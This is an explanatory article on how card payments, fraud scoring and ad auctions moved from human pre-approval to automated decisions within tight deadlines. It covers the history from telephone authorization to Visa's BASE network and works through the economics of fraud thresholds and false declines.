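# How card payments, fraud checks, ad auctions and electronic trading stopped waiting for human approval

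## Why a person cannot approve every case

Card payments, fraud checks, advertising sales and stock trading once depended on people approving or rejecting each case. A bank clerk approved a large purchase over the telephone, an advertising buyer agreed to a placement, and a trader accepted or refused an order. Software now makes nearly all of these decisions, usually in less than a second. People in these industries write rules, set limits, test systems, handle unusual cases, stop things that go wrong and correct mistakes afterwards. Pre-approval, meaning a person's consent to one particular action before it takes effect, has mostly disappeared. This history matters now because companies are building AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools to pursue a goal) and must decide which actions a person should approve first.

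### Three decisions and the time they allow

When a shopper taps a card, the card network carries a request to the issuer, the cardholder's bank, which approves or declines it. On Mastercard's network, the request typically reaches the bank in less than 300 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), according to *What AI builders can learn from fraud models that run in 300 milliseconds*, an article on the company's fraud system. That time includes calculating a fraud score, which estimates how likely the transaction is to be fraudulent. When Mastercard announced its newer scoring technology in 2024, it said scoring took less than 50 milliseconds.

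Those are typical times, and the actual limits are looser. *Issuing real-time authorizations*, a guide from the payments company Stripe for businesses that issue cards through it, gives 2 seconds as the limit for an answer. If a person needs 20 seconds to read the amount, the merchant and the account's recent purchases and then decide, that is ten times the limit. The 20 seconds is an assumption, and it is fast for a purchase that looks odd.

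An ad view leaves less time for a decision. Websites and apps sell many of their ad spaces through real-time bidding, an automatic auction for a single view that runs while the page loads, or "while a consumer is waiting," in the words of the industry's technical standard, quoted in PPC Land's *Real-time bidding*. Google, which runs a large ad exchange, gives bidders between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to answer, depending on the ad format and auction type. A human buyer who took 20 seconds would need 20 times the longest of those limits and 250 times the shortest.

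A stock order needs no set time limit, because the price a trader wants is available only until someone else trades at it or the other side withdraws it. When automated firms are competing for the same price, it can be gone in far less than a second. A person who studies the order for 20 seconds can usually still trade, but only at whatever price is left.

### What a late answer is worth

Computer scientists call a system "real-time" when its answers must be on time as well as correct, and they classify deadlines by the consequences of missing one. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a failure of the whole system, as in a heart pacemaker. With a firm deadline, a late answer has no value, but occasional misses only reduce the system's quality. With a soft deadline, a late answer keeps some of its value, which shrinks as the delay grows. For example, software that keeps airliners' flight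 plans current can run a few seconds behind without much harm.

Most of the systems in these four industries are firm, meaning that they reject late answers but tolerate a few of them. Google excludes every bid that arrives after the deadline, but a bidder still qualifies for ad views from a given location as long as no more than 2% of Google's requests there run over time. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if an issuer answers too late, the payment times out and normally goes to stand-in processing, in which the network answers on the issuer's behalf. For cash machines and for purchases on Maestro, a Mastercard debit brand, an issuer's performance counts as substandard when timeouts, outages and malfunctions together affect more than 2% of transactions for two consecutive months. Penalties start at $15,000. In Europe the threshold is 1%, in any two months out of six.

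A late answer can even leave a false entry in the accounts. *Managing timeouts*, a guide from Marqeta, another company that runs card programs for businesses, gives an example. Marqeta asks a customer's system to approve a $100 payment, gets no reply for three seconds and declines it. A few seconds later the customer's system approves the payment, but the shop has already received the refusal. Unless the customer's system detects the timeout and reverses the entry, its books will show a $100 payment that never happened.

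Deadlines vary more in trading. A delay of some seconds may cost little or nothing for a pension fund that buys shares over a whole day. An order aimed at one particular price has a firm deadline, because approval is too late once another trader has taken that price.

With a firm deadline, someone has to decide in advance what happens if no answer comes. Stripe lets each customer choose whether a timeout means approval or refusal. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, an article on stand-in software that the company launched in 2020, reported that issuers approved 93% of payments on average when they were available, against 67% under the fixed stand-in rules used when they were unavailable. Banks had written those rules cautiously because they could not review the payments themselves. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, all 600,000 affected payments failed.

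Those figures come from breakdowns, but they suggest that if a bank put a 20-second human review inside a 2-second limit, a preset default rule would decide every payment before the reviewer could answer. The bank would be paying for reviews that had no effect.

### Volume

One of two obstacles to approving every case by hand is the number of cases, which more staff could in principle handle.

Johan Gerber, who heads security products at Mastercard, said in VentureBeat's *Mastercard's 160 Billion Transactions* (2026) that its network handles roughly 160 billion transactions a year, with peaks of almost 70,000 a second, typically around 23 December. If a person spent 20 seconds reviewing each transaction, a year's reviews would take about 890 million hours. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, so this would require some 494,000 reviewers. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael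 Miebach, reported more than 175 billion transactions for 2025 in *Annual CEO Letter* (2026), which raises the total to about 540,000 reviewers. Mastercard has a little over 39,000 employees, although the thousands of banks that issue the cards would have to do the reviewing.

Annual totals understate the difficulty because shoppers do not spread their purchases evenly over the year. By Little's law, the number of reviews in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each review takes. If each review takes 20 seconds, an average of about 5,000 payments a second keeps roughly 100,000 people busy at once. A peak of 70,000 a second needs 1.4 million people, provided the surge lasts at least 20 seconds.

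The assumption about review time drives everything here, so it is worth varying:

| Seconds per review | Hours of work a year | Full-time reviewers | Reviewers at work at once in a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 million | 25,000 | 70,000 |
| 5 | 222 million | 123,000 | 350,000 |
| 20 | 889 million | 494,000 | 1.4 million |
| 60 | 2.7 billion | 1.5 million | 4.2 million |

Even these numbers understate the difficulty, because they assume that every reviewer is busy for every paid minute. Payments arrive in bursts. A bank that staffed for the average would build up a queue in each burst, and answers that missed a firm deadline would be useless. Overloaded software has the same problem. PPC Land describes advertising bidders that queue every request until response times climb and requests time out, while better-designed ones reject some requests so they can answer the rest. To avoid queues,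 banks would need enough reviewers for late December, most of whom would be idle in March.

The obstacle here is money. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour, 20 seconds of attention costs about 11 cents, or nearly $18 billion a year for the whole network, excluding supervisors and idle time. Eleven cents is hard to justify on a $3 coffee, though it is trivial on a $900 television. Reviewing fewer payments would lower the bill. If software passed one payment in a thousand to a person, about 494 people could do the year's reviews.

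### Latency

The other obstacle is latency, the time a single case takes from request to answer, and hiring more reviewers does not reduce it. A thousand reviewers can clear a thousand payments in 20 seconds, but each shopper still waits 20 seconds. Training cannot close the gap either, because a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which is already longer than the shortest limits in an ad auction. Someone who decided in one second could just about answer within Stripe's limit, but that is probably too little time for a real review.

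At the current deadlines, no amount of money would make it possible for people to approve every case in advance. Whether the deadlines have to be this short is a separate question. Stripe allows 2 seconds for a decision on a card payment, and Marqeta allows 3. Increase, a third company in the same business, allows 4, according to its guide *Real-time decisions*. Nothing about card payments themselves explains a twofold difference. Limits also vary in ad auctions. A 2015 note in Magnite's *OpenRTB Specification for Bidders* gives 250 milliseconds as the usual limit for the exchange's auctions, and 150 to 160 for a small share of ad views. The industry's common format for bid requests has a field, tmax, where the exchange enters the limit in milliseconds.

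The time limit can also vary from case to case. A patent filing, *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*, describes a way for a card network to give an issuer more time to respond to some payments, depending on details such as the type of merchant or terminal. The extension has to end before the merchant's own system times out.

That last condition explains why no single company can relax its deadline very far. Each company's deadline falls within a longer one set by someone else. Marqeta's 3 seconds have to fit within the card network's limit, and the network has to respond before the shop's terminal times out, while a customer stands at the till with other people behind. A 20-second card payment is physically possible, and shoppers put up with longer waits when clerks gave approval by telephone. But a network that went back to such waits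 alone would probably lose business to faster ones, and so would an ad exchange that left a page half empty for 20 seconds. In trading, rivals set the deadline directly, since each firm has only as long as its fastest rival takes. A rule that slowed everyone equally would remove much of that pressure.

### Where human judgment can go instead

If people cannot decide each case at the moment it arises, they can still decide things before it, around it or after it.

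Before any case arises, people write rules, design and test the system, and choose its defaults. Much of this work consists of setting standing limits, which are rules or ceilings that a machine then applies to every case. This takes far less labor than reviewing each case, because a committee can spend a month on a rule that then governs a billion payments. But the committee sets the rule without seeing those payments. Visa's old stand-in rules, used when a bank was offline, applied to whole blocks of card numbers, so a customer with a clean twenty-year record got the same treatment as one who had opened an account a week earlier. A bank that issues Mastercard cards also cannot make its stand-in limits as strict as it likes, because Mastercard requires them to be at or above its own default levels.

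While the system runs, people can decide exceptions, which are the cases that the automatic rules pass to a person. Passing on only a few cases keeps the volume manageable, but a person still takes just as long to decide each one. Exceptions are therefore useful only when the case can wait, either because the law or the contract allows a delay or because the system refuses first and lets the customer try again. People can also halt the whole system. They have more time to do this than to approve a single case, because they only have to act before the damage grows too large, but it can grow quickly. If a fault affected all of Mastercard's traffic and an operator took one minute to notice it and stop it, about 300,000 payments would go through in that time at the average rate, or 4.2 million at the December peak.

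The deadline no longer applies after the decision, so a reviewer can spend an hour on a payment that took a third of a second, reverse it if it was wrong and change the rule that let it through. This works only if the effect can be reversed or somebody is obliged to cover the loss. Liability also gives the people who set the limits a reason to set them well. Under Mastercard's rules, the issuing bank is liable for every payment that stand-in processing approves on its behalf, even though nobody at the bank saw the request. An ad view is harder to put right, because the advertiser can get its money back but the viewer has already seen the ad.

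## Card authorization from telephone calls to computers

Authorization is the card issuer's decision to approve or decline a payment before the sale goes through. In the 1960s, bank clerks approved some card purchases one at a time, over the telephone. Within about twenty years, computers had taken over most of this work. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007) traces the change at Visa and its rivals through trade papers, company documents and interviews with people who built the systems.

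### A purchase in 1968

By 1968, Bank of America had licensed its BankAmericard, the forerunner of Visa, to 254 banks, and about 6 million people carried one. When a customer paid with the card, the shop assistant first compared the price with the shop's floor limit, the amount below which a merchant could accept a card without asking anyone. Airlines and hotels had higher limits, but in most shops the limit was $50, or $100 if the card had a star on the front. A $120 coat was over both limits, so the assistant had to telephone the acquirer, the merchant's own bank.

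A clerk there looked at the first four digits of the card number to see which bank had issued it. If it was the clerk's own bank, the clerk searched a printed list of "hot" cards, which were stolen or blocked for some other reason. The clerk then checked a large binder of account sheets, which showed each customer's balance, credit limit and history of purchases and payments. The binder was only as current as its last printing, so the clerk also checked a handwritten list of the approvals given since then. If everything was in order, the clerk read out a short code and the assistant wrote it on the sales slip.

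If another bank had issued the card, the clerk put the shop on hold and called or telexed that bank, where a second clerk checked the same kind of lists and binder. The first clerk then gave the shop the answer. Such payments, called interchange transactions, were still rare in most places, but two banks in Seattle and Tacoma, about 30 miles apart, had so many that their clerks called each other in the morning and kept the line open on a speakerphone.

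Estimates from the time put the average wait for authorization at 5 to 20 minutes. Chuck Russell, who later ran Visa, told Stearns that a $35 purchase could take 15 to 20 minutes, which "didn't make you very popular at the point of sale."

This was full pre-approval, though it probably involved less judgment than the word suggests. The clerk mostly checked a card number against a list and an amount against a limit, and a computer could do both once someone had entered the records.

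### The floor limit and the people who exploited it

If a merchant followed the rules, the issuer had to pay even when the purchase was fraudulent. Issuers would ideally have authorized every sale, but they could not afford to. Banks charged merchants about 3.5% of each sale on average, so a $10 purchase brought in 35 cents, which had to cover the clerks, the telephone calls and all other expenses. A shopper facing a ten-minute wait might also give up and pay cash.

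The floor limit balanced the cost of checking against the risk of fraud. If a check costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of purchases are bad ones that the check would stop, then checking a purchase of amount *A* saves *pA* on average. The check pays for itself when *A* is greater than *c*/*p*. Suppose, for illustration, that a call costs 50 cents and one purchase in 100 is bad. The break-even amount is then $50. For more reliable customers, with one bad purchase in 200, it is $100, which presumably explains the star. Jewelry stores attracted more fraud than shoe stores, so the same reasoning gives them a lower limit. If the cost of a check drops to one cent, the break-even amount drops to $1, and there is little reason to have a floor limit.

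The formula treats the share of bad purchases as fixed, but thieves could raise it, and they soon learned the limits and made many purchases just under them. Until Congress banned the practice in 1970, banks mailed cards to people who had not asked for them, and thieves, often postal workers, stole cards from the mail. A thief could use a stolen card for a week or more before the issuer saw the first sales slip. More than a month could pass before the intended recipient got a bill for a card they did not know existed.

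Merchants found ways around the system. Nearly all the merchants in one study that Stearns cites complained about the wait, and some admitted steering customers toward cash or a cheque when a purchase was over the limit. Others judged customers by their appearance and skipped the call, or reused the code from an earlier sale, knowing that the issuer was unlikely to notice. Suburban shops in particular avoided checking cards against the hot list for fear of offending customers. Some merchants put through under-limit sales on stolen cards and split the money with the thieves.

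A merchant who skipped a required call took over the risk of fraud. But to recover the money, the issuer had to file a chargeback, which reverses a completed payment after a dispute, and prove that the merchant had not called. This required a manual audit, and most card centers were already struggling to keep up with their ordinary paperwork.

Nobody knows exactly how much the banks lost. Federal Reserve studies put total losses on bank cards at $12 million in 1967 and $115.5 million in 1970, but those totals cover more than fraud. The *Nilson Report*, an industry newsletter, estimated fraud alone at $140,000 in 1967 and $2.2 million in 1969, though many of the people Stearns interviewed disputed the newsletter's accuracy. Both sets of figures rose about tenfold or more within three years, but card use was also growing quickly.

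### Computers take over the decision

Authorization was slow because the clerk had to search through paper, and because an interchange purchase needed a second call. Card processors fixed the paper search first, since a company could do that without its competitors' cooperation.

National Data Corporation, a processor in Atlanta, seems to have been the first to authorize card purchases by computer. Merchants still telephoned, but the operators who answered only typed the details into a terminal connected to the company's central computer. Each bank chose its own rules, and the computer applied them without human involvement. Most banks only had the computer check a list of bad accounts. Some had it track how much each customer could still spend and what they had bought in the past seven days. An average authorization took 22 seconds. In the summer of 1971 the company added shop terminals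 that read the raised numbers on the card optically, and the average fell to seven seconds. Oil companies were the main users.

Credit Systems Incorporated, which processed cards for banks in Missouri, Kansas, Illinois and Kentucky, automated the telephone call as well. From early 1971, a merchant with a touch-tone telephone, then a fairly new device, could key in a purchase by following recorded prompts and hear a recorded approval. Only an employee could refuse a purchase. When the rules did not allow one, the computer switched the call to an employee, who looked at the purchase and the account on a screen and made the final decision.

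The trade press gave no reason for this design. Stearns suggests that the company may have wanted a person to confirm any decision that could embarrass an honest customer, or that people at the time may have found it improper for a recording to deliver a refusal. The arrangement used staff sensibly. Most purchases presumably passed the rules, so employees spent their time on the few where a second look could change the result. But no one reviewed the approvals, so wrong ones went through.

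Omniswitch, a New York service that opened in June 1970, handled the second call for merchants who took Master Charge, now Mastercard. Two organizations held most of the local accounts, and one of them, First National City Bank, did not want to move its customers' records onto the other's computer. Omniswitch therefore left the records where they were, and its own computer used the first digits of the card number to forward each request to the right machine. One machine was across the room and the other was about nine miles away. The issuer's computer could send back an approval, a refusal or a referral. A referral required the merchant to speak to the issuer's staff before completing the sale, which let issuers bring a person into a decision that a computer normally made.

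When Omniswitch began testing terminals in shops in June 1971, the average authorization time fell to 15 seconds. This was almost too fast for the merchants, so the company added a delay to give them time to react.

A few months later, a bank in Columbus, Ohio, tried doing without a floor limit. City National Bank and Trust issued cards with magnetic stripes to 20,000 residents of a wealthy suburb and put 58 terminals in 29 shops. Its computer checked every purchase made with the card at those shops, however small. Customers made only about 20,000 transactions in the first 100 days, or one per card. The equipment worked, so checking every sale was technically possible in 1971, but terminals of this kind cost $500 to $1,000 each, which only a busy shop could justify.

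### BASE

None of these systems covered the whole country. National BankAmericard Inc., an association that the BankAmericard banks had set up in 1970 and that later became Visa, discussed a shared national system with American Express and with Interbank, the association behind Master Charge. Dee Hock, the head of National BankAmericard, opposed the idea and withdrew from the talks in June 1971. Hock later wrote that a single system would centralize power, though Stearns thinks he may just have objected to any system he did not control. National BankAmericard rejected 13 bids from outside suppliers and designed its own network, BASE (BankAmericard Authorization System Experimental). It opened in April 1973, on time and within its $3 million budget.

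BASE carried messages between banks and left the decisions to the issuers. An acquirer's clerk typed a request into a terminal, and a central computer in San Mateo, California, forwarded it to a terminal at the issuer. Because many issuers received so few requests that nobody watched the screen, the association persuaded the manufacturer to add a bell. When it rang, a clerk looked up the account, which some banks still kept in printed reports, and typed a reply. When BASE opened, only four banks had connected their own computers to it. If an issuer took too long to reply, BASE could use stand-in processing.

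An interchange authorization that had taken four or five minutes now took 56 seconds. Where the issuer had not connected a computer, the average was closer to a minute and a half. Sending the request by computer instead of by telephone therefore saved around three minutes, even with a clerk still answering. Connecting the issuer's computer saved only about another half minute, which gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from human decisions.

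Stearns argues that 56 seconds was fast enough to make the card a real competitor to cash and cheques. Beyond what he calls a "threshold of indifference", extra speed matters little to users, and they choose on other grounds. The acceptable wait tends to fall over time, and rivals can lower it further by persuading people to expect more. In 1973, customers and merchants would accept a wait of nearly a minute, about 28 times as long as Stripe now gives its customers to decide on a payment.

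BASE did not affect purchases where the same bank served both the shop and the customer, because their authorization requests never reached the network. It also left the floor limits in place, so most purchases still went through without authorization.

### The terminal pilot

To check every sale, Visa needed a terminal that a small shop could afford. By the late 1970s the available machines cost $1,000 to $2,000 and needed a dedicated telephone line with a large monthly fee. In 1979 Visa began writing specifications for a simpler device that would dial out over the shop's ordinary telephone line. It would have a small keypad and a display, would only authorize purchases, and would cost less than $500. Visa also ruled that every card issued after 1980 must have a magnetic stripe in its standard format, so any terminal could read any card.

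Four manufacturers supplied 800 terminals, and Visa's member banks placed them with different kinds of merchants in various parts of the United States. The trial ran from June 1980 to December 1981. Merchants put every card through the terminal, whatever the price of the purchase. An authorization typically took 20 seconds, at most half as long as a voice authorization.

During the trial, issuers declined more than 10,000 purchases that would have gone through under the old procedures, and merchants recovered more than 3,000 cards. One bank reported that thieves ran out of the shop when they saw a stolen card go through the terminal. If all 800 terminals were in use throughout, the extra refusals come to about one per terminal every six weeks. People who had to look up every card by hand would probably stop if it led to a refusal so rarely, as many merchants already had.

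Chargebacks against the participating merchants fell by 82%, but this figure measures the merchants' losses rather than all fraud. Under the old rules, a merchant who missed a card listed in the printed warning bulletin could lose the value of the sale plus a $10 handling fee. The terminal now checked the card, so merchants no longer made that mistake. The 10,000 refusals aren't a count of fraud either, because they include any honest customers whom the issuers turned away by mistake.

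As late as 1980, merchants obtained authorization for only 12 to 15% of interchange transactions. The rest were below the floor limit, and issuers still learned of them only after the sale, though BASE had been running for seven years. Issuers must have checked a larger share of the money spent, since the purchases above the floor limit were the larger ones. Even so, most cardholders had never needed anyone's approval for an ordinary purchase. Automation replaced the clerk who authorized large sales, and it also added a check on small ones, where the only safeguard had been a printed list that many shop assistants ignored.

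The terminals' good results were not enough to spread their use, so Visa proposed lowering interchange, the fee an acquirer pays the issuer when a customer pays by card. The rate for purchases authorized through a terminal would be 1%, about 20% below the average at the time, and acquirers could pass part of the saving on to merchants. The large issuers resisted because interchange was an important source of their income and the warning bulletin already gave them a convenient way to charge losses back to merchants.

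Hock got around them at a board meeting in Bermuda in 1982. He wanted the American banks to commit to authorizing 80% of interchange transactions within five years. He left the proposal off the agenda, found out when each director was flying home, and raised it only after enough of the likely opponents had gone. The remaining directors adopted it unanimously. Reaching 80% took seven years because larger merchants bought new technology only at set points in a planning cycle of several years, even though a terminal could pay for itself within weeks or months.

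### The end of floor limits and referrals

The last floor limits took much longer to disappear. *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023), a notice from the European acquirer Nets, states that Visa's zero floor limit requirement took effect on 18 October 2019. From then on, merchants needed a special agreement with Nets to accept Visa cards offline, meaning without contacting the issuer. Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns, also tells merchants that they must get authorization for every transaction they submit, regardless of the amount. Visa later planned to extend its 20-cent "Zero Floor Limit" fee to refunds from July 2022, according to Worldpay from FIS's *Merchant Network Updates Fall 2021* (2021).

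The hot-card list remained in use a little longer. Visa's rules (Visa, 2024) required merchants to check its list, the Card Recovery Bulletin, for purchases below the floor limit until 12 April 2024, except at terminals that read chips. The term "applicable Floor Limit" still appears in another rule in the same edition.

Referrals have nearly disappeared too. Visa has forbidden issuers to send them since at least October 2016, when it last updated the rule. If an issuer sends one anyway, Visa's network ignores the request for a telephone call and decides the payment using the issuer's stand-in settings. An issuer that wants a person to review a Visa payment therefore has to approve or decline it first.

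The codes are still in use elsewhere. A guide for software developers from Shift4, a company that connects merchants to the card networks, explains what to do when the issuer replies "R", usually because it suspects fraud. The clerk telephones the number on the screen, gets a code and types it in, much as a shop assistant did in 1968. Some clerks still make up a code to avoid the call. Shift4 recommends an on-screen warning against this, because the merchant can lose the value of the sale and be fined. Online shops have no clerk to make the call, so their software treats an "R" as a refusal.

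## How a card payment is scored and decided today

Because Visa bans referrals, a bank's employees have to put their judgment about Visa payments into rules beforehand. Those rules combine a fraud score with other facts, such as the account balance, to determine whether the bank approves the payment, refuses it, or asks the customer for more proof.

### The path of one payment

Suppose someone buys a $200 pair of headphones online. The shop's system sends the card details and the price to the acquirer, which passes them to the card network as an authorization request. The network forwards the request to the issuer, often with a fraud score attached. The issuer's answer travels back through the network and the acquirer to the shop. PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes the same route for a Visa payment, and the route has barely changed since BASE.

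Companies check for fraud at several points along a payment's route. Ant International, a payments company, serves merchants through its Antom brand, so its check presumably runs at the merchant's end. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 250 milliseconds for the whole check. In the middle of the route, Mastercard (2025) advertises decisions in under 125 milliseconds. At the issuer's end, *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative system at a European retail bank with a limit of 200 milliseconds. The longer waits in the table come from worked examples in a patent filing, *System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout*.

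| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching past payments, merchant's end | 50–60 ms | Han and colleagues |
| Running the fraud model, merchant's end | 47 ms on average, 120 ms limit | Han and colleagues |
| Whole fraud check, merchant's end | 250 ms limit | Han and colleagues |
| Network's fraud check | under 125 ms | Mastercard |
| Issuer's fraud check | 200 ms limit | Mestre and colleagues |
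| Network's wait for the issuer | 10 s limit | Patent filing |
| Whole trip, there and back | about 10 s | Patent filing |
| Merchant's wait before canceling | 120 s | Patent filing |

The rows come from different companies, so they can't be combined into one timetable. As an illustration based on the last two, if the shop's system waits 120 seconds and an ordinary trip takes 10, the network could give the issuer up to 110 seconds and still return an answer in time. A bank employee could review a payment in that time, although many shops probably wait less.

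### What goes into a fraud score

The bank model that Mestre and colleagues describe calculates its score from 87 facts about each payment. Some concern the purchase itself, such as the amount, the currency and the type of merchant. Others cover the distance from the cardholder's home, whether the device is familiar, and how the customer proved their identity. The rest show how many times the card has been used for purchases in the past hour, day and week, and for how much, compared with that customer's habits. The model adds up the results of 250 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests.

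A card network can draw on payments from many banks. Visa (2024) says that its score uses more than 500 attributes and two years of account history, and that 8,000 financial institutions use the score.

Ant International's new model is much larger, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), of which about 1.7 billion are active for any one task. It uses the past payments of the user, the card and the device, the details of the current payment, and a map of links between users. To find out how much each kind of information mattered, Han and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the share of fraud that fell within the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. The full model caught 10.08% of fraud in this offline test. Without the links between users it caught 5.53%, and without the past payments only 1.79%. A version with only the current payment's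 details and related business statistics caught 0.33%, no better than picking payments at random. Past payments apparently help the model detect fraud far more than the details of the current payment do.

Banks began scoring payments with neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, in the early 1990s. HNC, a San Diego company, had trained networks to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees, and it adapted them to detect card fraud in a product called Falcon. By 1993 Falcon monitored almost 25 million accounts, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. Before Mellon Bank adopted a similar system from Nestor, it flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. Its investigators made about 150 calls a day and found one fraud a week, or roughly one per thousand calls. With the neural network they made 120 calls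 a day and found four frauds, or one per 30 calls. Mellon's scores helped investigators choose whom to call, while today's scores help decide whether to approve a payment.

### From a score to an answer

Visa says that most refusals happen because the customer has reached an activity limit or does not have enough money, and that only a small portion are due to suspected fraud. Stripe automatically refuses a payment if the card program's balance is too low, without querying the program's own software.

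For the remaining payments, the issuer needs rules for what to do at each level of risk. Under a simple set, it might refuse every payment with a score above 90, ask for proof between 60 and 90 if the merchant is abroad, and approve everything else. The issuer's fraud specialists can write these rules themselves or buy them. Mastercard sells ready-made rule sets, rules for a particular country or problem, and custom rule writing. The person whose judgment decides a payment may therefore work for the network and never have met the issuer's customers.

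The networks also restrict the rules that issuers can set. In several regions, Mastercard requires issuers to refuse a payment when a chip card fails and the terminal falls back on the magnetic stripe. Other rules limit how often issuers can refuse. A bank that issues Mastercard credit cards must approve at least 70% of cash machine requests, and no more than 10% may fail for lack of funds.

When a payment is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the issuer can ask for proof that the real cardholder is making it. Online, this can happen in a separate step before authorization. At that point, Stripe lets a card program approve the attempt, refuse it, or challenge the cardholder, for example whenever the price is above a certain amount (*Issuing real-time authentications*). Increase allows 2 seconds for this choice, half the time it allows for the authorization itself. Another method, which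 Stripe also offers, is to refuse the payment and text the customer, who can try again after confirming the purchase.

A challenge brings a person, the cardholder, back into the decision before the money moves. The cardholder can meet the deadline much more easily than a bank employee could, because they are already there and know whether the purchase is genuine. The bank also doesn't have to pay them.

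Too many challenges would annoy honest shoppers, so the networks restrict them. In the European countries that require strong proof of identity, a merchant can mark a payment as low risk. Mastercard then forbids the issuer to demand proof unless its monitoring suggests a high risk of fraud or the customer has used up an allowance for small payments. If an issuer demands proof for more than 10% of the requests where the merchant's side has claimed an exemption, Mastercard automatically enrolls it in a service for such cases.

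Some issuers also send doubtful payments to an analyst. The bank that Mestre and colleagues describe either blocks a suspicious payment or queues it for an analyst, depending on the payment's value and the model's confidence.

### Where to draw the line

How likely must fraud be before a bank should refuse? Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *C* the cost of a false decline, which is the refusal of a legitimate payment. Approving costs *pL* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is cheaper when

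*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For the headphones, *L* is $200. *C* includes the fee the bank would have earned and, more importantly, the chance that an annoyed customer will switch to another card. If *C* is $20, the threshold is 20/220, or about 9%. The bank should therefore approve a payment with about an 8% chance of being fraudulent, even though it will lose $200 on roughly one in twelve such payments.

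The threshold depends heavily on the amount. With the same *C*, it falls to 1% for a $2,000 laptop and rises to 50% for a $20 lunch. *C* is partly a guess, because a bank cannot easily tell how many customers left over a refusal. Whoever sets *C* decides how much an honest customer's trouble is worth across millions of payments.

The bank can also challenge a payment by asking for proof. Suppose that a challenge costs an honest customer $2 worth of trouble and that one thief in ten gets past it. For the headphones, a challenge then costs an average of 2(1 − *p*) + 20*p* dollars. This is less than the cost of approving once *p* is above about 1%, and less than the cost of refusing until *p* reaches about 47%. The bank would therefore refuse outright only above about 47%, and would challenge the payments between 9% and 47% that it would otherwise have refused.

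The formula works only if the score is an accurate probability, so that about nine of every 100 payments scored at 9% turn out to be fraudulent. Many scores only rank payments from safest to riskiest. With those scores, a company can set an intervention budget, a fixed share of payments to act on, and start with the riskiest.

### Ant International's test

Ant International used a budget of 0.5% when it tested its new model on live payments between June 8 and October 14, 2026. It randomly assigned payments to one of three models. XGB-Online, a set of decision trees that the company already used and refits from time to time, received 32.1% of the payments. A neural network based on a 2021 design called SAINT, also already in use, received 37.4%. The new model received 30.4%.

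Until August 2, all three models scored payments but did not intervene. The company waited to learn which payments were bad, and then counted how many of them each model had placed in its top 0.5%. This share is the model's recall. From August 3, each model's scores decided real payments under the same policies and the same 0.5% budget, and the company compared chargebacks as a share of the money that customers successfully spent. The card results from Han and colleagues are as follows:

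| Model | Recall in the top 0.5% | Change in chargeback rate | Same, adjusted for date |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGB-Online | 7.39% | baseline | baseline |
| SAINT-style | 16.52% | −12.66% | −12.49% |
| New model | 29.79% | −28.28% | −26.09% |

The last column corrects for brief shifts in each model's share of traffic during the test.

The fourfold rise in recall agrees well with the drop of about a quarter in chargebacks. If each model stopped exactly the fraud in its top 0.5%, the old trees would miss 92.6% of fraudulent payments and the new model, the best of the three, would miss 70.2%, which is 24% less. The measured drop in chargebacks is slightly larger, perhaps because recall is based on the number of payments and the chargeback rate on their value.

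Han and colleagues report larger improvements over XGB-Online across all the payment businesses in the test, at 37.74% for chargebacks and 37.88% for total losses after disputes. The two-stage card comparison is easier to interpret because it separates the weeks when the models had no effect on payment decisions from the weeks when they did. Both sets of results include only chargebacks that arrived by October 25, eleven days after the test ended. More will have arrived since, and they could change the comparison if late disputes are more common for one model than another.

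The model took 46.66 milliseconds on average and returned 99% of its results within 80.16 milliseconds, so a model with billions of parameters can run within a 250-millisecond limit. It is this fast partly because Ant International works out the links between users in advance and only looks them up when a payment arrives.

Thieves also learn from refusals. Han and colleagues examined a cluster of suspicious payment histories in which people kept retrying at the same merchant, typically within five minutes. In one case, the person changed cards after the first refusal and both card and device after the second. The third attempt, 120 seconds after the first, went through.

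### The honest customers who get refused

Fraud is rare, so even a good model flags mostly legitimate payments. *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp) puts the rate at one transaction in a thousand, or 1,000 frauds in a million payments. Suppose a company blocks 0.5% of that million, or 5,000 payments. If its model catches 30% of the fraud, 300 of the blocked payments are fraudulent and 4,700 are legitimate, which is nearly 16 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

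The same arithmetic with the recall of each model in Ant International's test gives a surprising result:

| Model | Thieves stopped | Good customers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| XGB-Online | 74 | 4,926 |
| SAINT-style | 165 | 4,835 |
| New model | 298 | 4,702 |

The new model stops four times as many thieves as the old tree-based model, but it spares fewer than 5% of the honest customers the old one stopped. Even a perfect model that had to use its full budget of 5,000 declines would stop 4,000 honest customers, because there are only 1,000 thieves. With a fixed budget, the people who set its size affect the number of false declines more than the engineers who build the model.

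Refusing all 5,000 payments would lose money at the costs assumed earlier. Stopping 300 frauds at $200 each saves $60,000, while refusing 4,700 good customers at $20 each costs $94,000. The policy would save money only if a false decline cost less than about $13. Savings would exceed costs much more easily with a milder intervention, such as a text message, or with a higher rate of fraud. Han and colleagues do not report how many honest customers their model stopped, so these figures illustrate the problem and are not an estimate for Ant International.

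Other published figures are much better. Mastercard advertises false-positive ratios of 5 to 1 and 3 to 1, which is the number of legitimate payments flagged for each fraudulent one. At the bank that Mestre and colleagues describe, 71% of flagged payments were fraudulent and the model caught 83% of all fraud. With 4.2 million payments a day and a fraud rate of 0.08%, that means flagging about 2,800 fraudulent payments and 1,100 legitimate ones a day. The ratios are hard to compare because each depends on how common fraud is and where the company sets its threshold. A company can improve its ratio by flagging fewer payments, but it then misses more fraud.

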